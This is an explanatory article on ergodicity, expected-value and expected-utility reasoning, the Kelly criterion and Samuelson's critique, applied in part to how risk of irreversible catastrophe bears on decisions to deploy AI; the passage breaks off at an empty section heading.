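# Non-ergodic risk and expected-value reasoning in decisions to deploy AI

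## Averages over many cases, averages over time, and ruin

A risk is non-ergodic when the average outcome across many parallel cases differs from the average outcome for a single case over time. The idea comes from statistical physics and probability theory. It matters for decisions because the most common rule for choosing under uncertainty, maximizing expected value, uses averages across cases. The rule is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add the products, and choose the option with the largest sum. Some gambles have a high expected value and still ruin almost everyone who keeps taking them.

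People who argue about AI often use the same kind of expected-value calculation, because releasing a powerful system will probably do some good but has a small chance of doing irreversible harm. Whether the problem with the gambles also applies to these decisions depends on the details of each case, and a few definitions are enough to show which details matter.

### Expected value and expected utility

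The sum in the rule is the expected value. If a gamble pays x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂, and so on, then

E[X] = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

A fair die has an expected value of 3.5, though no throw ever shows 3.5.

Money is a poor measure of what people care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells an example that Daniel Bernoulli gave in 1738. A lottery ticket costs 9,000 ducats and offers an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Its expected value, 10,000 ducats, exceeds the price. Yet Bernoulli thought that only a rich man should buy it, because money means less to people the more of it they have, and a pauper would lose more by losing than he would gain by winning. Decision theorists therefore replace each payoff with its utility, a number for how much the outcome is worth to the person deciding, and average those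 numbers instead:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

This is the expected utility, which equals the expected value only if the decision-maker values each extra ducat (or each extra life) as much as the one before.

### Two averages

Suppose someone records a quantity x, such as a prize, for n people over T rounds. The ensemble average runs across the people at one moment:

ensemble average at round t = [x₁(t) + x₂(t) + … + xₙ(t)] / n

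The time average runs along one person's history:

time average for person i = [xᵢ(1) + xᵢ(2) + … + xᵢ(T)] / T

For a very large number of people, the ensemble average equals the expected value. The quantity is ergodic if the two averages agree in the limit:

lim (n → ∞) ensemble average = lim (T → ∞) time average

The average from throwing 6,000 dice once will be close to 3.5, and so will the average from throwing one die 6,000 times. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) uses "ergodic" to mean only that the average over many cases equals the average over time. Mathematicians attach further conditions to the word, but the paper's argument about decisions needs only this equality. Peters and Adamou belong to a research programme, ergodicity economics, whose members think that economists have assumed the equality far too freely. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic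 World on a Network* (2024), which uses the same pair of formulas, says that real systems in which the assumption is justified are "the exception rather than the norm".

### One round for many players, many rounds for one

In Russian roulette, the average over many cases differs from the average over time. One of a revolver's six chambers holds a bullet. The player spins the cylinder, puts the gun to his head and pulls the trigger. Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, adds a prize of $10 million in a passage from *Fooled by Randomness* that the website Farnam Street quotes.

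If 600 people each play one round of Russian roulette for 10 million dollars, about 500 win the money and about 100 die. If each death counts only as a prize of zero, the average is 5/6 × 10 million, or about 8.33 million dollars per person, and anyone who goes by expected value should play. Taleb describes the aftermath as rich survivors and "a very large cemetery".

If one person plays round after round, he survives n rounds with probability (5/6)ⁿ, which is 48 per cent for four rounds, 16 per cent for ten and about 1 per cent for twenty-five. The bullet comes up eventually with probability one. His winnings then stop while the number of rounds keeps growing, so his time average tends to zero, whereas the ensemble average in the first round was 8.33 million dollars.

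A player who never stops wins five prizes on average before being killed, so the expected total for the whole series is 50 million dollars. Multiplying the one-round average of 8.33 million by a hundred rounds would give 833 million, but this wrongly assumes that the player survives to play every round. The 8.33 million is a per-decision expected value, which includes only the next payoff, while the 50 million is a lifetime expected value, which takes account of every later payoff that ruin would cancel. Critics and defenders of the rule do not always have the same one in mind.

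In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, a tutorial on training software agents by reward, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) call Russian roulette a classical illustration of non-ergodicity, but it meets one of their two definitions of ergodicity. The strict definition requires the two averages to agree at every round, while the looser one requires them to agree only after the ensemble has also run for a very long time. Roulette fails the strict test but passes the loose one, because after enough rounds nearly all 600 players are dead, as is the single player who keeps playing, and both averages are zero. The discrepancy is between the average across players at the start, which is when people decide, and the history that follows.

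Someone who can pool the results can actually collect money based on the ensemble average. A promoter who recruits the 600 players and takes a tenth of every prize earns about 833,000 dollars per player without risking death. Peters and Adamou argue that an expected value matters to a decision-maker only if many real parties pool and share their results, or if the quantity is ergodic and the decision-maker stays around long enough for the average to settle. Otherwise, it is an average over imagined worlds, only one of which will happen.

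Defenders of expected utility have long appealed to repetition. By the law of large numbers, a gambler's average gain over many independent trials almost certainly comes close to the expected gain from one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people make many important choices only once or a few times, and that trials can influence each other: a failed course of antibiotics makes the next course more likely to fail. Ruin is the extreme case, because a fatal first round prevents any later ones.

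Expected utility also has a defence that does not rely on the long run. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among gambles obey certain axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. This result applies to a single choice as well as to repeated ones. Philosophers dispute the axioms, but showing that a game is non-ergodic does not by itself refute them.

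### Compounding and ruin

Baumann and colleagues describe several ways a reward can become non-ergodic, including an environment that keeps changing. The two that matter most for decisions about risk are gains that compound and states that nobody can leave.

Because gains and losses compound, the average over many cases can differ from the average over time even without a fatal event. Suppose each round either adds half of a player's wealth or takes half of it away, with equal chances. Starting from 100, the expected wealth stays at 100. After two rounds, the four equally likely outcomes are 225, 75, 75 and 25, which average 100, though three of them are below 100. Over many rounds, a few enormous fortunes keep the ensemble average at 100 while nearly all players lose money. A win and a loss, in either order, leave three-quarters of the money, so over a long history wealth shrinks by about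 13 per cent a round. The time-average growth rate, which is the expected change in the logarithm of wealth per round, is ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.5, or about −0.14.

Mathematicians call a state that a process can never leave an "absorbing state". Taleb, Read and colleagues use this idea in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) to define ruin as a loss without recovery. Their examples are a gambler who has lost his fortune and cannot return to the table, and a species that has gone extinct.

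The remedies differ. A player whose wealth compounds always has something left and can slow the decline by staking less of it. A roulette player gets no such relief, and raising the prize does not help him live any longer. He can play fewer rounds or find a revolver with more chambers. (Taleb compares ordinary life to a revolver with hundreds or thousands of chambers, and remarks that after a while one forgets about the bullet.)

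### The deployment question

An AI system awaiting release presents a gamble with a bullet in it somewhere. With probability 1 − p the release brings a gain G. With probability p it brings a loss L from which nobody recovers. If holding the system back brings neither gain nor loss, someone who maximises expected value approves the release when (1 − p)G is larger than pL, which means when

p < G / (G + L)

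The right-hand side is the deployment threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which the rule still allows deployment. If the loss is 999 times the gain, the threshold is one in a thousand.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) makes a calculation like this in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, where he explains why he joined the advisory panel of Jacob Tsimerman's new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. If mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, Gowers writes, the expected number of lives saved is "over eight million". The calculation counts only people alive today. It multiplies 0.001 by a world population of a little over eight billion, so the 0.1 per cent must mean a reduction of 0.1 percentage points.

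The figure of eight million lives saved is an average over outcomes. On the simplest reading, the work has one chance in a thousand of saving everybody and otherwise changes nothing, so no outcome saves eight million people. Gowers uses the figure to argue for effort against the risk, which few would dispute. But the same calculation can also be applied to releasing an AI system. If a release adds a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of extinction, the expected loss is about eight million lives. A strict maximiser of expected lives would still approve the release if the system could be relied on to save nine million, say by speeding up medicine.

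### Three questions to ask of every case

Does the bet repeat? Can the bettor vary its size? And how does the bettor score ruin?

Repetition can turn a small risk into a large one. Taleb and colleagues state this as a theorem that anyone who takes a tiny chance of ruin, survives, and keeps taking it will eventually be ruined with probability one. If the chance is one in ten thousand per exposure, the cumulative chance of ruin passes 50 per cent after about 6,900 exposures and 99 per cent after about 46,000. These results assume that the risk per exposure stays roughly constant. If it halves each time, the total chance of ruin stays below one in five thousand, even over an endless series. Taleb and colleagues also distrust the label "one-off", because whatever makes one such risk look reasonable will make the next look reasonable too. But if a bet does come only once, the time average is of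 little use, because there is no long history to average over.

A gambler can often choose what fraction of her money to bet, and the Kelly criterion is a rule for choosing the fraction that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. In Russian roulette, the player can't stake only part of his life. An AI release could be either kind of bet. A developer can offer a system to a hundred users before offering it to a hundred million, but that reduces the stake only if the possible catastrophe grows with the number of users.

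Roulette looked attractive at an average of 8.33 million dollars per player because death counted as zero. If death counts as a loss of 60 million dollars, the average for a single round drops to minus 1.67 million, and a maximiser of expected value refuses even the first round. The break-even loss is 50 million. The decision therefore depends on how much worse ruin is than the other outcomes, not just on whether it is the worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the general point with an umbrella and a 60 per cent chance of rain. If carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry without it 10, taking it has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving it at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

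Some ways of scoring outcomes give ruin a value of negative infinity. Log utility, on which each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of value, does this when wealth is zero. Taleb and colleagues get a similar result for humanity as a whole by adding up the destruction over all future time. The total is infinite, so no finite gain can make up for even the smallest probability of ruin, and the deployment threshold falls to zero. But infinite scores cannot rank two options that both carry some chance of ruin. Taleb and colleagues avoid part of this problem by treating certain risks as zero for practical purposes, such as the natural variations that the Earth has survived for three billion years. Their conclusions then depend heavily on which risks they treat as zero.

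## Kelly's gambler: how much to stake on a favourable bet

Unlike a player of Russian roulette, a gambler betting money can usually choose the size of his stake. The best-known rule for choosing it came out of telephone engineering. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) asked what a noisy communication channel is worth to the receiver. Claude Shannon had already defined the rate at which a channel transmits information, but his theorem gave that rate a meaning only for suitably encoded messages. Kelly wanted a situation in which the rate would matter without any coding, so he imagined a gambler with a private wire.

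Kelly's gambler receives the results of baseball games between evenly matched teams by wire before the public hears them, so he can still bet at even money. If the tips are always right, he bets everything every time, and after n bets he has 2ⁿ times his starting money. If noise on the wire means each tip is right only with probability p, betting everything still gives the highest expected wealth, (2p)ⁿ times his starting money. Kelly remarked that this "would be little comfort", because a gambler who kept betting everything would go broke with probability one.

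### Deriving the rule

Suppose the gambler instead stakes the same fraction f of his money on every bet. A win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After W wins and L losses, in whatever order, his wealth is

Vₙ = V₀ (1 + f)ᵂ (1 − f)ᴸ

Taking the logarithm and dividing by the number of bets gives his growth per bet, (W/n) ln(1 + f) + (L/n) ln(1 − f). By the law of large numbers, the share of wins settles at p and the share of losses at 1 − p, so his growth per bet settles at

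g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

This is the time-average growth rate. To find the stake that makes it largest, set the derivative to zero:

p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f) = 0, which gives f = 2p − 1

The best fraction to stake is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. At that stake, the gambler's money grows at a rate, in doublings per bet, equal to Shannon's transmission rate, which was the result Kelly was after. A wire that is right 60 per cent of the time carries about 0.029 bits per game, so the gambler doubles his money about every 34 games.

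For other odds, suppose a winning bet pays b dollars for each dollar staked. The same steps give

f = [bp − (1 − p)] / b

Kelly's rule is that gamblers should stake a fraction of their fortune equal to the edge, which is the expected profit per dollar bet, divided by the odds. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, uses several bets that all have an edge of 14 per cent. A bet won 57 per cent of the time at even money calls for 14 per cent of the gambler's fortune, while a bet won 19 per cent of the time at five to one calls for only 2.8 per cent. Both bets earn the same average profit per dollar, but the second loses far more often.

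Kelly used the logarithm because wealth multiplies from bet to bet, so the logarithms of the growth factors add up, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. He did not take it from a theory about how people value money. He also described a gambler who should ignore the rule because his wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This man's gains add up instead of compounding, so he should put the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected value.

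### A coin that wins 60 per cent of the time

For an even-money bet with a 60 per cent chance of winning, the Kelly stake is 20 per cent of the gambler's wealth. A gambler who stakes everything on each bet has an expected wealth of 1.2ⁿ times her starting money after n bets, or 6.2 times after ten. But only 0.6 per cent of such gamblers have anything left by then. Each of them has 1,024 times what she started with, and they account for the entire average.

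The median and the average pull apart for smaller stakes too, as the figures for 100 bets show:

| Stake per bet | Long-run growth per bet | Median wealth after 100 bets (start = 1) | Expected wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.5% | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 20% | +2.0% | 7.5 | 50 |
| 40% | −0.2% | 0.78 | 2,200 |
| 100% | certain ruin | 0 | 83 million |

Expected wealth keeps rising with the stake, but median wealth peaks at the Kelly fraction and then falls. After a hundred favourable bets, the gambler who stakes 40 per cent of her money each time has typically lost about a fifth of what she started with.

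Growth turns negative at a stake of about 39 per cent. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, works out the corresponding threshold for a coin that wins 53 per cent of the time. The Kelly stake there is 6 per cent, and a gambler who regularly stakes more than about 12 per cent will almost surely see her money dwindle towards zero. She never reaches zero, because she stakes only a fraction of her money each time, so this isn't an absorbing state. Thorp, who used the rule at the blackjack table and later in the securities markets, still calls it ruin.

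### What Breiman proved

Kelly compared his gambler only with others who also bet a fixed fraction each time. In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), Breiman allowed the rival any strategy, including one that changes with past results. He found that, with probability one, the ratio of the Kelly gambler's fortune to the rival's grows without limit, unless the rival's bets come to resemble Kelly's closely enough. Against any particular rival whose bets don't, the Kelly gambler also has the shorter expected wait to reach a target sum, once the target is large enough. For a fixed target some other strategy may be quicker, and Breiman could not find the quickest one, but he proved that its expected lead over Kelly's stays below a fixed number of bets however large the target. If the number of coin tosses is fixed in advance, the Kelly gambler's chance of reaching a given sum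 approaches the best possible chance as that number grows.

*Optimal strategies for repeated games*, a later extension, shows that after any number of bets, the expected value of the ratio of a rival's fortune to the Kelly gambler's is at most one. In the 60 per cent game it is exactly one for every fixed stake, even though the reckless gambler in the table has by far the higher expected wealth. The reckless gambler's enormous fortunes come from runs of luck that also make the Kelly gambler rich, so they count for less when divided by the Kelly gambler's fortune.

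Most of these theorems concern the limit, which may take many bets to approach. Thorp's gambler with the 53 per cent coin needs about 385 bets to double her money. According to *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance*, the Kelly strategy can also take very many plays to outperform other strategies in business ventures and undiversified speculative investments, where the risk is high. In a simulation that Ziemba reports, 1,000 gamblers each started with 1,000 dollars and made 700 Kelly bets with the 14 per cent edge. The median gambler finished with 17,269 dollars and the unluckiest with 18.

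### Samuelson's objection

In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, first published in 1971, the economist Paul Samuelson grants that after a long series of bets, a gambler is "virtually certain" to have more money with the Kelly strategy than with another strategy. But he denies that this makes it the best strategy, or even approximately the best, for someone who maximises expected utility. Such a person considers the size of each possible gain and loss as well as its probability, so the rare cases in which the Kelly gambler falls behind can matter a great deal.

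His counterexample uses utility functions that are powers of wealth. Suppose a gambler's utility is the square root of her money, so that four times the money is worth twice as much to her. In the 60 per cent game she maximises

0.6 √(1 + f) + 0.4 √(1 − f)

which is greatest at f = 5/13, or about 38 per cent. Since her wealth after n bets is a product of n independent factors, the expected square root of it is the expected square root for one bet raised to the nth power. So the same stake is best for her whether she plays once or a million times, and a longer horizon never brings her any closer to Kelly's 20 per cent.

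After 100 bets, her median wealth is only 1.1 times her starting wealth, compared with 7.5 times for the Kelly gambler. He is ahead of her about 82 per cent of the time after 100 bets, and about 99.9 per cent of the time after 1,000. She can know all this and still be choosing correctly by her utility function, which rates a hundred bets at her own stake as highly as a guaranteed fiftyfold gain, compared with a guaranteed twentyfold gain for a hundred bets at Kelly's stake. The gap between these two guaranteed gains widens as the number of bets increases.

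Samuelson returned to the subject in 1979 in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big*. He conceded that the log maximiser will beat him "with odds that go to one", but said he would still act on his own tastes for risk. Kelly's rule maximises expected utility over any number of bets only for someone with log utility.

In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Samuelson (Larry, not Paul) and Steiner (2025) explain the disagreement by showing that, over a long horizon, an investor with power utility chooses the Kelly portfolio for a distorted set of probabilities. The gambler with square-root utility stakes 38 per cent, as a Kelly gambler would if he expected to win 69 per cent of the time. Histories in which she wins that often contribute most of her expected utility, although the chance of doing so well over 1,000 bets is roughly one in a billion. A more cautious gambler, whose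 utility is −1 divided by her wealth, stakes about 10 per cent, as if she expected to win only 55 per cent of the time. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether anyone ought to base decisions on such unlikely histories, but they note that hopes of extraordinary wealth lead to choices that "almost surely disappoint", and that fears of ruin rule out extraordinary wealth.

Commenters on *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization*, a forum post, have the same dispute about Bob, a gambler who plays the 60 per cent game and cares only about expected money. If Bob stakes everything a hundred times, he is practically certain to end with nothing. One commenter replies that Bob would endorse this beforehand and have nothing to regret afterwards, since he could not have done better with what he knew. On this view, people who find Bob absurd really object to his utility function, because hardly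 anybody values the second billion dollars as much as the first. Another commenter thinks the problem is that the game is open-ended. If Bob can play for as long as he likes, he never leaves with any winnings, because under his rule he always bets again. But a Kelly gambler would also keep betting unless somebody gave him a reason to stop.

Little of the mathematics is still disputed. Ziemba, who defends the Kelly strategy, calls Samuelson's points theoretically correct. Kelly himself wrote that if the game stopped after a set number of bets, the right stake would depend on how the gambler valued being broke against having a fortune. The growth argument shows what will almost certainly happen to each strategy over a long enough run, but it doesn't settle how much a person should care about the exceptions.

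Log utility also treats having no money as infinitely bad. *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards*, another forum post, objects that a young doctor with no savings is hardly in that position. For an even-money bet won three times in four, the Kelly stake is half of one's wealth. If future earnings add 20 per cent to that wealth, the stake rises to 60 per cent of the money in hand, and if they exceed present savings, the stake is all of those savings. Most of the disagreement here is about what counts as the bankroll, because someone who can earn the money again is not ruined by losing it.

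### The colleague who wanted a hundred bets

Samuelson had attacked a related idea earlier, in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). He had offered some lunch companions a coin-toss bet that would win them 200 dollars or lose them 100. One of them refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would gladly take a hundred such bets. He would need only 34 wins in a hundred tosses to come out ahead, and the chance of that is above 99 per cent.

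Samuelson proved that someone who maximises expected utility can't consistently refuse one bet but accept a series of a hundred, provided he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series might bring him to. After 99 rounds, the colleague would rather not play the last one, whatever he has won or lost, so the last bet makes the series worse. The same reasoning then applies to the 99th bet, and so on back to the first. Playing a hundred times makes a loss less likely, but it raises the largest possible loss from 100 dollars to 10,000.

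Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long series might be worth taking if single bets became acceptable at higher levels of wealth. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, recounts how later economists found that some expected-utility maximisers would refuse one bet but accept many. Samuelson's colleague might have been one of them, though the reason he gave would not have shown it.

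The 1963 paper also tests the principle that seems to lie behind the colleague's answer, which is to pick whichever option will more probably leave you better off. Anyone who follows it must accept a bet with a 51 per cent chance of winning a million dollars and a 49 per cent chance of losing a million. The principle can also rank options in a circle. For example, suppose option X is slightly more likely to bring a small gain than a large loss, Y brings nothing, and Z is slightly more likely to bring a small loss than a large gain. X will probably beat Y, and Y will probably beat Z. But Z beats X about three-quarters of the time, because X does better only when its small gain coincides with Z's small loss. Kelly's rule avoids this problem because it ranks strategies by growth rate, and a ranking by a single number can't be circular. But defenders who recommend the rule merely because it will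 probably come out ahead are relying on the principle that has the problem.

### Betting less than the formula

Many people who use the rule stake only part of what it prescribes, often half, which is called fractional Kelly. They usually do this because nobody knows p exactly, and overestimating it does more harm than underestimating it.

In the 60 per cent game, a gambler who thinks she wins 70 per cent of the time stakes 40 per cent and slowly loses money. If she thinks she wins 80 per cent of the time, she stakes 60 per cent and loses about 8 per cent a bet. Underestimating her chances slows her growth, but at worst she sees no edge and doesn't bet. Small errors in either direction do about the same harm in this game, since stakes of 10 and 30 per cent both give growth of about 1.5 per cent a bet. When the edge is thin, however, even a small overestimate can turn growth into loss. Someone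 with Thorp's 53 per cent coin who believes it wins 57 per cent of the time will stake 14 per cent, and her money will shrink in the long run.

Staking half the Kelly amount protects against this and gives up surprisingly little growth. In the 60 per cent game it keeps three-quarters of the growth, and the gambler who wrongly believes in 70 per cent stakes 20 per cent, which is the full Kelly stake for the true odds.

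Bias is a better reason for the cut than uncertainty. People tend to overrate their chances, and Thorp's case for betting less, as reported in *Why fractional Kelly* (2023), rests mainly on that tendency. Uncertainty alone does not justify the cut. The formula for g(f) is linear in p, so a gambler who is unsure of p but has the right average for it should stake the same as one who knows it. The post's simulations are roughly consistent with this. For a bet with an average 70 per cent chance of winning, random variation with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points moved the best stake only from 40 to 38 per cent.

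A small risk of total loss that the gambler has overlooked can matter more. Take a share that rises or falls by a quarter, with a 60 per cent chance of rising. The Kelly stake is 80 per cent of one's wealth. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that the share becomes worthless, and the other 99 per cent divides as before, the best stake drops to about 49 per cent. At 2 per cent it drops to about 32. (The post's own simulations put these at 46 and 39 per cent.)

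Some gamblers stake less than Kelly because they dislike the swings. A full Kelly bettor has about a one in two chance of seeing her bankroll fall to half its starting value at some point, while a half Kelly bettor's chance is about one in eight. In Ziemba's simulation, 84 of the 1,000 full Kelly gamblers ended with half their money or less, compared with 10 of the half Kelly gamblers. The median final fortune was 17,269 dollars for full Kelly and 8,043 dollars for half Kelly. That is a bad trade for someone with log utility, but it suits a gambler whose utility is −1 divided by wealth. Her best stake in the 60 per cent game is almost exactly half of Kelly's.

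### When the stake cannot be divided

Samuelson thought his lunch companion should have asked for a hundred bets, each risking 1 dollar to win 2, rather than a hundred bets of the original size. The total at risk would then stay at 100 dollars, and the outcome would become much more predictable. According to Samuelson, insurance companies reduce risk in this way, by dividing it among more owners. Merely insuring twice as many ships doubles the possible losses along with the possible gains.

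The forum post about Bob also describes Alice, who can buy a hundred one-dollar tickets at a time, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of doubling. She can bet all her money every round and expect it to grow by close to 20 per cent. Bob has to put whatever he bets on a single ticket, and the best growth he can expect is about 2 per cent a round. Alice gets close to the ensemble average because she holds many independent bets at once. If all her tickets won or lost together, she would be in Bob's position.

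Bob can at least choose how much to pay for his ticket. Kelly named the ability to vary the bet as one of two essential requirements of his theory, the other being that the gambler can reinvest his profits. Breiman and Thorp go further and assume that money is infinitely divisible. In practice it isn't, but Thorp points out that a minimum bet makes little difference as long as it is small compared with the gambler's capital. Ziemba adds that a gambler who rounds his stakes down will, at worst, be left with a single unit and have to stop.

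Suppose a gambler is offered an even-money bet that wins 99.9 per cent of the time. If she can choose her stake, the Kelly fraction is 99.8 per cent of her money. If she must stake everything or nothing, the growth formula contains the term 0.001 × ln 0, which is minus infinity, so she should not bet. This would still be true if the prize were a million times larger or the chance of loss were one in a billion.

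## A coin that adds 50 per cent or takes 40 per cent

The standard example in ergodicity economics is a bet on a fair coin. Heads adds 50 per cent to the player's wealth and tails takes away 40 per cent. Ole Peters, the physicist who developed the field, used the bet in a public talk in 2011. The field's first textbook, which he and Adamou published in 2025, opens with it, according to the Santa Fe Institute. In the basic version, the player must bet all her wealth on every toss.

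In *The infamous coin toss*, Peters starts with a large number of players who have 100 dollars each. After one toss, half have 150 dollars and half have 60, so the average is 105. The average rises by 5 per cent with each further toss, so expected wealth after t tosses is 100 × 1.05ᵗ dollars.

A player who starts with 100 dollars and throws heads and then tails goes to 150 and then to 90. Tails followed by heads also leaves her with 90. Two heads leave her with 225, and two tails with 36. These four sequences are equally likely and their average result is 110.25 dollars, which is 5 per cent growth per throw, but three of the four end below 100. Recovering from a 40 per cent loss takes a gain of about 67 per cent, and heads adds only 50 per cent.

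Over a long series, about half the tosses are heads, so the player's wealth changes by a typical factor per round of

√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

This is a loss of about 5 per cent a round. To come out ahead she needs heads more than 55.7 per cent of the time. The chance of that is 38 per cent after ten rounds, 14 per cent after a hundred and about one in 7,000 after a thousand. (It is only 25 per cent after two rounds, because she then needs heads both times.)

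After a hundred rounds, expected wealth is about 13,150 dollars and median wealth is 52 cents. Half of the expected wealth comes from the roughly one player in 160,000 who throws at least 72 heads. When Baumann and colleagues simulated ten players, all ended with almost nothing, and a standard learning algorithm that could choose its own stake also lost money.

### Staking a quarter, or a half

A player who may hold back some of her wealth is in the position of Kelly's gambler. If she exposes a fraction α to the coin, heads multiplies her wealth by 1 + 0.5α and tails multiplies it by 1 − 0.4α. One of each multiplies it by

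(1 + 0.5α)(1 − 0.4α) = 1 + 0.1α − 0.2α²

Her time-average growth rate is half the logarithm of this product, which is largest at α = 0.25. The product is then 1.0125, so her wealth grows by about 0.6 per cent a round. At α = 0.5 the product is exactly 1, because a gain of 25 per cent and a loss of 20 per cent cancel. If she stakes more than half, her wealth shrinks in the long run.

| Share of wealth staked | Expected growth per round | Long-run growth per round | Median wealth after 100 rounds (start = 100) |
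|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +1.25% | +0.6% | 186 |
| 50% | +2.5% | 0 | 100 |
| 75% | +3.75% | −1.9% | 15 |
| 100% | +5% | −5.1% | 0.52 |

Kelly's formula gives the same answer. The player can win $1.25 for each dollar she can lose, so under the formula she should put 10 per cent of her wealth at risk. She does this by staking a quarter of her wealth, since tails takes 40 per cent of the stake. Even with this stake, she needs about 112 rounds to double her money.

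### The same tosses for fixed sums

Whether the coin is a good bet depends on whether gains and losses compound. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) compares the compounding game with one in which heads pays 50 dollars and tails costs 40, however much the player has. With these fixed sums, the player's average gain per round settles at the expected gain of 5 dollars, so the expected value is a good guide to her future.

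A player who tosses the coin a hundred times for fixed sums makes money if she throws at least 45 heads. If her gains and losses compound, she needs at least 56. About 73 per cent of players throw between 45 and 55 heads, so the same tosses would make them money when the sums are fixed and lose them money when they compound.

The fixed-sum game requires credit, since a player who starts with 100 dollars is in debt if the first three tosses are tails. Peters and Gell-Mann consider it a poor model of most people's finances, because it gives a millionaire and a poor person the same chance of gaining 10,000 dollars. They accept it as an approximation when the sums are tiny compared with the player's wealth.

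Abramowitz (2025), in *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria*, argues that we can't say whether a player should accept a single toss without knowing what happens to her wealth afterwards. She should play if she can spread her money over many tosses at once, but not if she must stake all of it on one toss after another. Peters and Gell-Mann call the one-shot gamble "ill-conceived", because a bet nearly always affects what the player can do next. They make an exception for a player who will die immediately after the toss, and say that their methods offer little insight into such cases.

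### Finding the right quantity to average

Peters's method starts from growth rates. *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters 2019) gives two examples without uncertainty. A job that pays 2,000 dollars a month is better than one that pays 12,000 dollars a year, although 12,000 is the larger payment. The growth rate here is the change in wealth divided by the time it takes. A savings account that pays 1 per cent a month is better than one that pays 4 per cent a year, but the balance compounds, so its growth rate is the change in its logarithm divided by the time.

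With uncertainty, the task is to find an increasing function of wealth, v(x), whose changes have the same probabilities in every round regardless of how rich the player is, and do not depend on earlier tosses. The average of a long series of such changes settles at their expected value, so the changes are ergodic even though wealth is not. Peters and Adamou call v the ergodicity transformation. The player should then choose the option with the highest expected value of

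g = Δv / Δt

where Δt is the time the gamble takes.

When gains add up, v is the identity function, v(x) = x. Wealth changes by +50 or −40 dollars in every round.

When gains compound, the changes in dollars grow with the player's wealth and the identity no longer works. The logarithm does:

ln(1.5x) − ln x = ln 1.5 ≈ +0.405

ln(0.6x) − ln x = ln 0.6 ≈ −0.511

Neither line contains her wealth x any longer. The two changes average about −0.053 per round, which again means a factor of 0.949.

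Peters and Adamou extend the method to wealth that fluctuates continuously. If b(x) is the size of the fluctuations at wealth x, the slope of the transformation is proportional to 1/b(x). Fluctuations of constant size give a straight line, fluctuations proportional to wealth give a logarithm, and fluctuations proportional to the square root of wealth give a square root. Fluctuations can also shrink as people get richer, which makes a fortune hard to lose. The curve can then bend upwards, and a poor person who wants her wealth to grow should take gambles that economists would call risk-seeking.

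Some processes have no such transformation. *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (2021) examines one class of them, gambles on when a payment arrives. Suppose each payment is 100 dollars and takes either one year or three, with equal chances. The average of the two yearly rates, 100 and 33 dollars, is about 67 dollars a year. But someone who collects one payment after another receives 200 dollars every four years on average, or 50 dollars a year. Because only the timing is uncertain, no function of wealth can reconcile the two figures.

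### The same formula as expected utility

If a person's utility function u is the same as v, maximising expected utility and maximising growth lead her to the same choices.

Peters first made this point about a much older puzzle. In the St. Petersburg lottery, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The lottery pays 1 dollar if this happens on the first toss, 2 dollars if it happens on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. The expected payout is infinite, yet few people would give even ten dollars for a ticket. Daniel Bernoulli's solution in 1738 was to average the logarithm of wealth. Peters (2010), in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, keeps the money as it is and changes the type of average. For a player with wealth w who pays c for a ticket, the time-average growth rate is

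g = Σ (½)ⁿ [ln(w − c + 2ⁿ⁻¹) − ln w]

with the sum running over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is also the expected change in log utility, so both arguments set the same limit on the price. It is about 5.50 dollars for a player with 500 dollars and about 10.40 for one with half a million.

Bernoulli's logarithm describes how much people value money, and he thought a square root would work nearly as well. Peters's logarithm instead comes from the compounding, so a square root would be wrong. Peters advises against saying the argument justifies log utility, because in his view the logarithm here "is not a utility at all".

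On Peters's account, a woman who refuses the compounding coin but accepts the fixed-sum one may be pursuing growth both times under different circumstances, although an economist might conclude that her tastes are unstable. The right choice also depends on wealth. Under the growth rule, somebody with 10,000 dollars should accept a ticket that wins 50 dollars or loses 40, because it amounts to staking 1 per cent of their wealth on the compounding coin. Somebody with only 100 dollars should refuse it, even if the two people have the same temperament.

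Peters and Adamou prove that the mapping also works in reverse. For any smooth enough utility function, they can construct a way for wealth to evolve under which maximising expected utility also maximises growth. Observed behaviour might therefore reveal what kind of process people believe they are in. People's apparent utility functions should also change when their wealth starts to evolve differently. Experimenters in Copenhagen tested this and report such a change, though economists dispute the interpretation.

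### What the programme claims

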